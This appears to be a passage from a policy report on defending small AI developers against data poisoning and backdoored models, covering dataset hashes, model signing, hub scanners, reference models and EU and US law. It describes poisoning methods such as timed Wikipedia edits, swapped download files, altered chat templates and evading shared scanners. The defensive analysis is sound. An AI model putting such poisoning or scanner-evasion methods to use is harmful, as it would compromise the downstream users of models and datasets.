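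The Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* notes that open datasets are hard to clean or withdraw when no central body hosts the data. Each research group had to learn of the problem, find its own copies and clean or remove them itself.

### Models trained on the old dataset

Deleting links from LAION-5B did not change the models already trained on it. To reliably remove the influence of the deleted images, a developer would have to retrain the model on the corrected dataset, and everyone who had adapted the old model would have to adapt the new one. The cheaper repairs for backdoors are a poor substitute, because these images taught the models a general ability that no single trigger controls.

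According to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*, Thiel praised LAION's improvements but said the next step was to withdraw the "tainted models". One was an older version of Stable Diffusion, which the Stanford researchers had identified as the most popular model for generating explicit images. It stayed on Hugging Face until Runway removed it in August 2024, a day before the news of the corrected dataset. Runway called the removal a planned retirement of code and models it no longer maintained. This stopped new downloads from that page, but people who already had the model could keep using and sharing it.

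## Which shared tools would help smaller users most?

Smaller users gain most when someone else runs a check once and publishes the result. Existing shared checks can show whether a file has changed since its publisher released it and whether it contains known types of malicious code. Far fewer checks exist for poisoned training data or backdoors in weights, which are harder for a small group to investigate alone.

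### Why small users don't pay for checks

Suppose examining a popular base model costs $20,000, and the result is worth $200 to each of the 1,000 university groups that use it. Together the groups would gain $200,000, ten times the cost, but no single group would spend $20,000 to gain $200. Each also has reason to wait for another to pay, because a published result is free to read. Economists call such a result a public good. In general, a check that costs c and is worth b to each of n users is worth doing when nb > c, but a user acting alone will pay for it only when b > c.

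Sharing the result of a completed scan takes very little work. Protect AI, a security company that scans models for Hugging Face, had scanned 4.47 million model versions by April 2025, according to its *4M Models Scanned*. In the previous 30 days it had answered 226 million requests for results, about 50 for every version scanned, in roughly 8 milliseconds each.

Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) write in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that companies have limited incentives to develop strong safeguards for open-weight models. They read the technical documentation of 16 popular models or model series. Of the ten most downloaded language models, six had documentation with at least one sentence about selecting training data for safety. They found no mention of methods for tracing a model's origins in the documentation for any of the 16, although some developers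 may use such methods without reporting them.

A published warning also helps only the people who look it up. Nguyen and colleagues found that 22.1% of 16,977 models flagged in Protect AI's public database still appeared in the code of at least one open-source project. None of the recurring code patterns they found for loading these models verified where a model came from. Some of the flags may be false alarms, so some of these projects may not be in danger.

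### Hashes for datasets

The maintainer of an image dataset can publish a hash of each image alongside its web address. If somebody buys a lapsed domain and replaces the pictures, the download software can detect the mismatch and discard the replacements. Carlini and colleagues added this check as an option to img2dataset, the program that made 75% of the requests they observed for images in these datasets. Hashes help only if the download software checks them. Two older face datasets came with hashes, but only one of the six most popular download scripts for each dataset verified them.

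Checking hashes also shrinks the dataset. Carlini and colleagues compared a 2018 copy of Conceptual Captions, a set of 3.3 million captioned images, with the files at the same addresses in 2023. About 2.9 million images were still online, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. A group that kept only exact matches would discard 62% of the images it could still download, many of which were probably just resized or compressed. A hash that tolerates small changes would keep more, but an attacker can design a poisoned image to match it.

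Hashes can't help if the poison was there when the maintainer compiled the dataset. Wikipedia publishes regular snapshots of its articles, and Carlini and colleagues found that an attacker could predict when the snapshot software would reach a given page. An attacker who made false edits just beforehand could have got them into the snapshot for an estimated 6.5% of English articles before editors reverted them. Of 35 other language editions, 22 were easier to poison, and the estimate for the most vulnerable was 25.3%. In practice, editing limits and account bans would keep these percentages much lower.

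Only the publisher of Wikipedia's snapshots can fix the problem of malicious edits for everyone who uses them. It could hold each snapshot for a day and apply corrections from trusted moderators before release. Carlini and colleagues estimated that allowing a day for corrections instead of five minutes would raise the share of malicious edits caught on English Wikipedia from 50% to 90%. Every project that trains on the snapshots would benefit, especially those working in languages with little other text. Common Crawl has no moderators who could do the same for the whole web.

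### Signatures and records of origin

An impostor can publish a poisoned model with a matching hash. A digital signature is harder to fake because it links the file to a key or account that the real publisher controls. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) announced a free tool for signing models of any format or size, developed under the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF). Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* shows how a user can verify a signature with one command.

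Some large companies have adopted the system. Nvidia has signed all its own models in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. OpenSSF describes a prototype for Kaggle, Google's model-sharing site, that signs models automatically when their makers upload them. Automatic signing would suit small projects, which may have nobody to manage keys. Hugging Face supports signatures on changes to a repository and recommends relying on them when loading risky file types.

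Signatures could help users spot fake models. In 2026 a copycat of OpenAI's Privacy Filter model reached first place on Hugging Face's trending list, according to The Hacker News' *Fake OpenAI Privacy Filter Repo Hits #1 on Hugging Face* (2026). It copied OpenAI's description almost word for word and installed software that steals data. The page showed about 244,000 downloads within 18 hours, though the attackers may have inflated the number. A missing OpenAI signature would have warned users only if they expected one and checked. Hosting sites could verify signatures for them and display the result.

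A valid signature shows who published a model, but the publisher may have trained it on poisoned data without knowing, so users also need to know what went into it. Hugging Face's "base_model" tags record which model an uploader started from, and Nguyen and colleagues used them to find 419 fine-tuned descendants of flagged models. A hosting site could use the same tags to warn the owners of all known descendants when somebody finds a fault in the original model.

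The tags don't help when an uploader leaves them out. Researchers can sometimes infer a model's parent from its weights, and Casper and colleagues say that testing whether two models are related takes little computation. But mapping all of Hugging Face would take millions of comparisons. Current methods also work poorly when a model was merged from several parents or when someone deliberately hides its origin.

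An AI bill of materials would record more, listing the models, datasets and software in an AI system. Infosecurity Magazine's *Global Cyber Agencies Issue New SBOMs for AI Guidance* reports that a G7 working group published a set of minimum elements on 12 May 2026, including the identity and origin of datasets. The elements are voluntary, and the document states that a bill of materials is not sufficient by itself. Allan Friedman, who used to lead the US government's work on such lists for software, liked many of the categories but thought many were hard to measure or define consistently.

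With such a list, the crop-disease group could check whether its base model was trained on a source later found to be poisoned. It would still have to trust the developer to list everything. Cryptographic proof of training could remove that need by showing that a developer had excluded particular data. Casper and colleagues say that the method currently requires too much computation for models with billions of parameters and would at best suit niche uses.

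### Scanning by model-sharing sites

Hugging Face displays results from several companies' scanners next to the files on its site. Cisco provides malware scanning for every public file, and VirusTotal (2025) announced that its results would appear there too. These scanners look for malicious code, including code in Pickle files that can run when a user loads a model.

Qin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *DITTO*, studied 10,023 popular Hugging Face repositories created in the year to June 2026 and found Pickle files in 9.3% of them. OpenAI, Nvidia and IBM had all published some. Hugging Face labelled the files as follows:

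| Hugging Face's label | Number of Pickle files |
|---|---|
| Safe | 5,840 |
| Caution | 2,998 |
| Unsafe | 21 |
| No valid result | 685 |

Qin and colleagues counted all 21 "unsafe" files as harmless. They also tested PickleScan, which Hugging Face uses, and found that it wrongly flagged 177 of 706 harmless files, or 25.1%. A company can ask its security staff to investigate such warnings, but a small group may learn to ignore them. The researchers' own scanner, DITTO, determines what a file would do when loaded and analyzes each suspicious operation in context. In tests on 959 harmless and 92 malicious files, it caught all the malicious files and wrongly flagged 0.7% of the harmless ones. The researchers assembled the test files themselves, so the results may favor their scanner.

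A single person can also protect many users. In November 2026, security researcher Düzgün examined 3.27 million public repositories and found five malicious ones, according to *Скачанные нейросети сами предлагают запустить троян* (2026). Two had a Windows trojan attached to the model file. All five had altered chat templates, which control how the user's messages reach the model, but the models otherwise seemed to work normally. The attackers first offered clean files and changed them after people had started downloading, according to 黃 in *免費本地AI藏致命木馬*. Hugging Face removed all five. The research team also released GGUF Radar, a free program that can check a model for such additions without downloading the whole file.

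None of these checks finds a backdoor that a model learned from poisoned data. Protect AI's database has a "backdoor" category, but Nguyen and colleagues explain that it covers hidden changes to a model's architecture. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) presents the company's research as groundwork for a practical tool to scan model weights. Casper and colleagues list evaluating thousands of models as an unsolved problem, because models have many different designs and people upload new ones every day.

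Computing costs alone would not prevent a site from scanning the weights of its popular models. If each scan took an hour on a graphics card that rents for $2 an hour, scanning the 10,023 repositories in Qin and colleagues' study would cost about $20,000. Each repository had more than 1,000 downloads a month, so the scans would cost less than 0.2 cents per download in the first month.

Investigating alarms would cost more than running the scans. If the scanner wrongly flagged 5% of the models, a specialist checking one a day would need about two years. Even so, a scanner run by model-hosting sites is probably the missing tool that would help downloaders most. They already get their models from these sites and wouldn't have to install anything, find reference models or interpret an ambiguous score. The scans would still miss many weak or unusual backdoors.

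### When everyone relies on the same scanner

If thousands of users trust one scanner, an attacker who gets past it can reach all of them. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025) reports that Hugging Face labelled malicious files in the Skops format "Safe", even though none of the site's scanners supported that format. Qin and colleagues tested a group of malicious files that none of three leading scanners could examine. Attackers can download most public scanners and test their files privately before uploading them.

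But without shared scanners, many small users would have no check at all, and different scanners miss different things. In another of Qin and colleagues' tests, one scanner missed every malicious file, while PickleScan caught them all. DEVOPSdigest's *JFrog Integrates with Hugging Face* reports that the security company JFrog, by its own evaluation, found 25 malicious models on Hugging Face that no other available scanner had identified.

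Hugging Face shows the most severe label from any of its scanners, so using several scanners means more harmless files get flagged. Suppose four scanners make their mistakes independently, and each misses 20% of malicious files and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones. Together they would miss only 0.2<sup>4</sup>, or 0.16%, of the malicious files, but they would flag 1 − 0.95<sup>4</sup>, or about 19%, of the harmless ones. Real scanners share some weaknesses, so the gain in detection would be smaller. A simpler improvement would be to label a file "not checked" when no scanner can read it.

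Relying on one site carries a similar risk. In July 2026, an intruder used a malicious dataset to break into the systems Hugging Face uses to process uploads. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no evidence of tampering with public models or datasets. OpenAI later said that one of its own models had caused the breach, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). If an intruder altered a signed model, users who verified the signature on their own computers could detect the change even if Hugging Face did not.

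### Shared lists of poison sources

A dataset maintainer who knows that a site serves poisoned text can delete its pages without judging the text itself. A blocklist of five sites would have removed all 4,917 generated documents that Zhang and colleagues found in Common Crawl, including the documents from the home-made trap, most of which text filters let through.

Casper and colleagues say that blocking known risky sources, such as sites with a lot of toxic content, is common but not standardised. A shared list of poison sources would need evidence for each entry and a way for site owners to appeal. It would also need dates, because a domain may have been harmless before it changed hands. The list would work less well against Poison Fountain, whose output can appear on otherwise genuine sites. Blocking those sites completely would also remove their real pages.

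Poisoners could check a public list of poisoned sites to see which of theirs maintainers had noticed, then move to new ones. The list would still help maintainers clean existing datasets, because poisoners couldn't remove pages already in old archives. A secret list would protect only the organisations with access to it, probably large developers and a few well-known projects. One compromise is to publish the addresses but withhold the detection method.

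How much publishing the list helps an attacker depends on the attacker's aim. Some site owners set traps to keep AI crawlers away, so being listed would serve their purpose. Someone planting a backdoor would have more reason to watch the list and move to other sites. They may also need only a few hundred documents, which they could spread over many sites that never appear on any list.

### Checkpoints and clean reference models

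Developers often save checkpoints during training, and publishing them would cost little more. At two bytes per parameter, a checkpoint of a 7-billion-parameter model takes up 14 gigabytes, so 20 would fit on an ordinary hard drive. With these checkpoints, people who download the model could find when a fault appeared during training or undo poisoned fine-tuning with little computation. At present, usually only the publisher can do this.

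A clean reference model costs far more, because it takes another training run. At $2 per card-hour, the 15,632 hours for one *Deep Ignorance* run would cost about $31,000. Each group would pay about $31 if 1,000 groups shared the cost, or nothing if a public funder covered it.

No single reference model would serve every purpose. A model trained without gardening sites could help the university group investigate false crop advice, but it might still have the original model's backdoor in its programming abilities. Whoever pays for reference models would have to choose which base models and data sources to investigate. The best candidates are probably base models with many descendants and fully open training data, since anyone could repeat the comparison with a different source removed.

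### What the university group could do in one afternoon

The crop-disease group could run the checks below with one graphics card and a base model of about 7 billion parameters. The times are rough estimates.

| Step | Time | What it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Verify the model's hash or signature using the developer's own page, and record the exact version | 15 minutes | A fake or altered copy |
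| Read the site's scan results and inspect the chat template and any attached files | 15 minutes | Malicious code or hidden instructions |
| Look up the model's parents, data sources and reported faults | 30 minutes | A known problem that the model may have inherited |
| Have a strong language model review the group's own examples, then read those it flags | 1 hour | Mistakes and obvious poison in the fine-tuning data |
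| Ask the base model and the adapted model the same 200 crop questions | 1 hour | Whether the wrong advice was already in the base model |
| Start a backdoor scan of the base model | The rest of the afternoon, perhaps overnight | A strong backdoor, especially one with a fixed response |

The first three steps rely almost entirely on work others have already done and shared. Recording the exact version also protects the group if someone later replaces the file, as the attackers did in November 2026.

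If the only suspicious finding is that the base model already recommends the wrong treatment, the group can rule out its own examples as the cause. It still can't tell whether the pretraining data was poisoned, contained an honest mistake or had a gap. The backdoor scan doesn't help here, because the bad advice needs no trigger.

Whatever the cause, the group can report the error on the base model's public page, where other groups could find it for free.

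## What could law and public funding change?

Governments could require or fund more shared checks against data poisoning, but so far they have done little of either. A European law will require protection against data poisoning, but only for some AI systems and not before December 2027. American state laws on advanced AI concentrate on catastrophes and leave out nearly all small developers. New legal duties also tend to take a larger share of a small developer's budget than of a large one's, so public money may help small users more than regulation does.

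### Poisoning in the EU AI Act

The European Commission's *Article 15* page explicitly covers data poisoning. Providers of "high-risk" AI systems must include, where appropriate, measures to prevent, detect and resolve attacks on training data or pretrained components. High-risk systems include many of those used in hiring, education, credit and law enforcement, and safety components of products such as medical devices, but a crop-disease assistant would probably not qualify.

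The provider is the organisation that puts the finished system on the market. *Cybersecurity of Artificial Intelligence in the AI Act*, a European Commission Joint Research Centre report on the original proposal, explains that the cybersecurity requirement applies to the whole system and a model alone is not a system. A start-up that turns a downloaded model into a hiring tool would therefore have to address poisoning in a model whose training data it may never have seen. The words "where appropriate" leave it unclear how much checking a start-up must do.

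Article 15 also requires systems to be as resilient as possible to ordinary errors and faults. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) points out that both attacks and accidents can change a model's outputs. A provider that finds a serious fault therefore can't excuse it on the grounds that nobody caused it deliberately.

None of this applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those in regulated products. The original dates were August 2026 and August 2027, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. Legislators said a main reason for the delay was that technical standards were late. One draft standard, described on iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282* page, covers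 data poisoning and model poisoning. Most systems already on the market when the rules start will be exempt until their design changes significantly.

Small firms will be able to submit simpler technical documentation and run quality controls in proportion to their size. The amendment extends this relief to somewhat larger companies, called small mid-caps. But the European Union still expects the same level of protection from all of them, so the relief reduces their paperwork without lowering the cost of checking training data.

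### Who benefits from the open-source exemption

Publishers of general-purpose models, such as the base models that small developers adapt, have had separate duties since August 2025. The European Commission's *Article 53* page lists four:

- keep technical documentation for regulators;
- give companies that build on the model information about its abilities and limits;
- have a policy for complying with copyright law;
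- publish a summary of the training data.

A model released under a free and open-source licence is exempt from the first two if its weights and basic technical information are public. The exemption doesn't cover models with "systemic risks", a category for the most advanced models. *What Open-Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act's Rules* (2025) adds that models developed for research can qualify for full or partial exemptions.

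The exemption saves a volunteer project a lot of writing, but it leaves people who build on the project's model with less information. The start-up with the hiring tool is entitled to documentation from a company that sells a closed model, but not from the publisher of an exempt open one. The start-up can examine the open model's weights, but this takes skill and still doesn't reveal the training data. inno3's *Open Source and AI* criticises the Act's definition of open source because it guarantees neither access to that data nor that the model can be reproduced in practice.

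The exemption also depends on the licence, not the publisher's budget, so a rich company can claim it for any open model without systemic risks. Limiting it to small publishers and to fully open models would preserve most of the relief for volunteers. Downstream users would then get either documentation or the data itself, except from small publishers that release only weights.

### What the training-data summary reveals

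Open-source publishers still have to produce the public summary because, according to the European Commission's *Recital 104* page, an open-source release does not necessarily reveal much about the training data. Since 2 August 2026, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*, regulators have been able to fine non-compliant publishers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Publishers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

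The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out what the summary must contain. The Commission designed the summary mainly to help copyright holders and others exercise their legal rights, so it is of limited use for investigating data poisoning. The template has a section on removing illegal content but no equivalent for poisoned content. Model providers report the amount of text in one of three ranges, and the middle one runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens.

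A publisher has to name a public dataset only if it makes up more than 3% of all the public data of its type used in training. If a publisher trained a model on 10 trillion tokens of public text, it would not have to name any dataset smaller than 300 billion tokens. A specialised farming dataset would almost certainly be smaller than that, although it could be the most likely source of false crop advice. For licensed data, the publisher only has to report that it used some and its type, such as text or images.

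Publishers that crawl the web themselves must list the domains that supplied the most content. Large companies must list the top 10%, while small and medium-sized firms must list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. After a crawl of 40 million domains, a large company would have to list 4 million and a small firm only 1,000. The lighter rule saves the small firm some work, but a user is much less likely to find a minor gardening site on its list.

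Many small developers use a public dataset instead of running a crawler, so they don't have to list domains. The dataset's name can be more useful to an investigator than a list of domains, which doesn't show which pages a company used. If the summary names FineWeb, anyone with enough computing power can search FineWeb for the false article.

Someone who modifies a model enough to become its new provider must name the original model, but only has to describe the data they added. Naming the original could help users find models derived from a poisoned one, much like the optional tags on Hugging Face. The requirement will not cover many small adaptations, because they don't change a model enough to make someone a new provider.

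### State laws on frontier models

California, New York and Illinois have passed similar laws for developers of "frontier" (the most advanced) models. The Illinois dates in the table below come from Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) compares the reporting deadlines.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
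|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, with safety frameworks and audits from 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Annual revenue above which the strictest duties apply | $500 million | $500 million | $500 million |
| Yearly independent audit | No | No | Yes |

California's SB 53 does not mention data poisoning (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Developers must explain how they protect the weights of unreleased models from tampering, but the law has no matching requirement for training data. They must report unauthorised changes to a model's weights only if somebody dies or is injured. Other harm must be reported mainly when it results from a "catastrophic risk", defined as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. A backdoor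 that stole passwords from a few thousand users would probably not have to be reported.

Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) says the Illinois law largely follows those of California and New York, so the other two probably have the same gap. The summary on LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) page does list cybersecurity among the subjects a developer's safety framework must cover. A company could include protection against poisoning in its framework, and the Illinois auditors could then check whether it kept its promise.

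California's SB 53 applies only to models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Mohri and colleagues estimate that the largest current pretraining runs use five times that many, while one *Deep Ignorance* run used about 3,200 times fewer than the threshold. Legislators left out smaller companies to avoid burdening them. Small developers therefore have no new paperwork, but the law doesn't protect their users either. Small developers may benefit indirectly if the law makes a large company more careful with an open-weight model that they later download.

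People who download models won't learn from incident reports which ones to avoid, because California exempts the reports from its public records law and will publish only anonymised totals, starting in 2027. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes similar limits in Illinois. A separate California law may be more useful because, according to CalMatters, it requires developers of generative AI systems available to Californians to publish documentation about their training data.

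### Who would pay for further measures

The table lists further measures policymakers could take, who would pay for each, and which of the three costs of defence each would mainly reduce.

| Measure | Who would pay | Cost it would reduce |
|---|---|---|
| Fuller disclosure of data sources | Developers | Detecting poison |
| Notices about discovered poison | Publishers and model-sharing sites | Repairing the damage |
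| Public testing or certification | Taxpayers, or developers through fees | Detecting poison |
| Clean public datasets | Taxpayers | Keeping poison out |
| Public computing | Taxpayers | Detecting poison and repairing the damage |
| Grants for dataset maintainers | Taxpayers or foundations | Keeping poison out and repairing the damage |
| Liability for poisoners | Poisoners, if victims can identify them and prove harm | Repairing the damage, and keeping poison out if it deters attacks |
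| Licensing and consent | Developers | Keeping protest poison out |

The evidence for these measures is mostly indirect. It comes from related problems, such as malicious code and illegal images, or from research on what defenders lack.

### Disclosing sources and warning users

The case for compulsory disclosure is that a shrinking share of Hugging Face downloads goes to models with available training data. Requiring the European summary to list the name and version of every public dataset used, however small, would improve it. Developers should already have this list, so providing it would take little work.

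Disclosure won't help users who don't know that a source was poisoned, so somebody has to warn them. Publishing a warning may not be enough, since many projects still referred to models flagged in Protect AI's database. The law could instead require publishers or model-sharing sites to notify known users directly.

The European Union has created a limited duty of this kind. When somebody turns an existing AI system into a high-risk one, the original provider must tell them about "known limitations and failure modes" and give them access for testing. A known backdoor would presumably count. The duty will take effect at the same time as the other high-risk rules. A provider can avoid it by stating clearly that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one, and cautious providers may do so routinely.

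A duty to report known faults also gives publishers a reason not to look for them. A volunteer project that scans its model and finds something suspicious would have to warn thousands of people, which it could avoid by never scanning. Legislators could reduce this incentive by waiving penalties for publishers who report promptly and by letting the hosting site send the notices.

Large customers can obtain similar rights by contract. Penningtons Manches Cooper's *Legal perspectives on AI data poisoning* recommends that buyers of AI systems demand guarantees about data integrity, rights to audit the supplier, deadlines for reporting incidents and a clear division of liability. A bank can insist on such terms, but the university group has nobody to negotiate with because it downloads its model for free under a standard licence.

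### Public testing and certification

Reese and colleagues consider it impractical for any single organisation to fully vet outside datasets and models. They recommend that organisations have a dedicated team or a certification body test AI models before using them in critical systems. A public body could do this for the base models that small developers use most. If each test cost $20,000, testing 500 models would cost $10 million. The body could also keep some of its scanning methods secret, so that attackers couldn't try their models against those methods beforehand.

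TrojAI is the closest thing to a trial of this idea. The US government paid for the research and the blind testing, and NIST ran a public leaderboard. Reese and colleagues report that researchers around the world used the programme's datasets to develop new methods, although participation was lower than hoped. However, the programme tested detectors on models with known backdoors, so it didn't show that a public body could reliably certify an unfamiliar model as clean.

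A certificate could therefore show only that a particular version of a model had passed certain tests. In *Data Poisoning Primer*, a study for an Israeli security institute, Hershkovitz (2026) warns that audits of finished models are expensive and may miss small, well-placed distortions. Users might also infer more from a certificate than it justifies. The Illinois audits are no substitute, because they check a company's legal compliance and don't test its models' weights for backdoors.

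How the body was funded would also matter. If every applicant paid the same fee, large companies could certify all their models, while volunteer projects might certify none. Users would then avoid the volunteers' models, even if these were just as safe. Free tests for the most downloaded models, whoever made them, would prevent this.

### Public datasets, computing and grants

A government could pay to assemble a large dataset from known sources, check it and keep it up to date. Small developers would probably save the most, especially those working in languages with little curated text. Large companies would benefit too, without making the dataset less useful to anyone else. The main risk is that any poison the checkers missed would reach every project that used the dataset.

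Public computing would let university groups do work that needs more graphics cards than they have. California's SB 53 set up a process for designing CalCompute, a public computing cluster that would preferably belong to the University of California and would include staff to help its users. The plan depends on the legislature funding it, according to the text in AGORA. In 2024, the US National Science Foundation began a pilot of the National AI Research Resource, which gives researchers access to computing, data and models. The EU's AI Factories offer start-ups and researchers time on public supercomputers.

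These programmes support AI research in general, so a group that wants to check somebody else's model would have to compete with groups building new ones. Reserving a share for defence would be fairly cheap. At about $31,000 per training run, $3.1 million would pay for 100 clean reference models the size of the one in *Deep Ignorance*. A non-profit and a British government institute produced that project together and released detailed results that others can use, which suggests what public support can achieve.

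Fixing a dataset takes people as well as computing power. Somebody has to investigate complaints, correct entries and warn users, and many maintainers do this with little or no funding. LAION took more than eight months to make one such repair. If 1,000 groups used a dataset, a grant of $150,000 a year for one maintainer would come to $150 a year per group.

Some useful measures don't need grants. For example, six of the ten maintainers whom Carlini and colleagues warned added hash checks. Grants would do more for work that takes staff time, such as reviewing edits to Wikipedia before each snapshot or examining suspicious sources.

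Hershkovitz argues that governments should treat public datasets and model-sharing sites as part of the national security "attack surface" and require agencies to control the origin and integrity of data much earlier. The argument is sound, since attackers can cause damage with few resources while defenders need many more to find and undo it. But if governments impose these controls on volunteer projects without funding them, some maintainers will give up, and their users will have fewer datasets to choose from.

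### Making poisoners liable

It is fairest in principle for the people who plant poison to pay for the damage, but victims would first have to find them, which Hershkovitz describes as an unsolved research problem. Hershkovitz's list of likely attackers also includes states, along with criminals, competitors and insiders, and a foreign intelligence service is unlikely to pay damages even if it is identified.

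The victim would also have to show that the poison caused the harm. The best proof would come from training a second model without the poison, which a large company could afford and the university group could not. Lawsuits would therefore mostly help large companies recover their losses. Small developers would benefit mainly if the threat of a lawsuit discouraged attacks on everyone.

Deciding who counts as a poisoner is also difficult. Someone who uploads a backdoored model under another organisation's name is clearly deceiving its users. But an artist who alters her own pictures before posting them never offered them as training data, and the developer chose to copy them. A law based on intent to harm could separate these cases, and Poison Fountain's organisers have stated their intent openly. Most poisoners don't state theirs, however, and false text looks the same whether its author was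 malicious or mistaken.

Legislators could make publishers liable for poisoned models. This would give users someone to sue, and it might persuade large companies to check their models more carefully. But volunteer publishers, who often can't detect a backdoor, might stop releasing models.

### Licensing and consent

Licensing could remove the motive for some protest poisoning, such as artists' use of Nightshade. If developers asked permission and paid, artists who accepted the terms would have no reason to poison their work. Developers would also know where their data came from, which would make the data easier to check.

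Licensing would have a limited effect on poisoning, because some artists object to AI training on any terms, and the people behind Poison Fountain want to damage AI systems, not sell data to developers. It also would not stop criminals or hostile states. Nobody has yet shown that a licensing agreement reduced the amount of poisoned data online.

Respecting authors' refusals to let others mine their work costs less than paying for licences. The copyright policy that the EU requires under Article 53 must include a way to identify and comply with these refusals, and open-source publishers are not exempt. If site owners saw developers obeying the refusals, some might no longer feel they need a trap. But site owners can't easily check, because the public summary names only some of the sites a developer crawled.

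Licence fees also favour large firms. Licensing one million images at $1 each would cost $1 million, which is 1% of a $100 million training budget but ten times a $100,000 research budget. If licensing became the only safe way to obtain images, only a few large companies might be able to train image models.

Copyright holders could charge developers according to their revenue or give free licences to non-commercial researchers. Some would refuse, especially because a company can later build a product on a model that a university trained under a free licence. Public funding could also pay artists and publishers for a shared dataset that small developers could use without negotiating thousands of separate licences.
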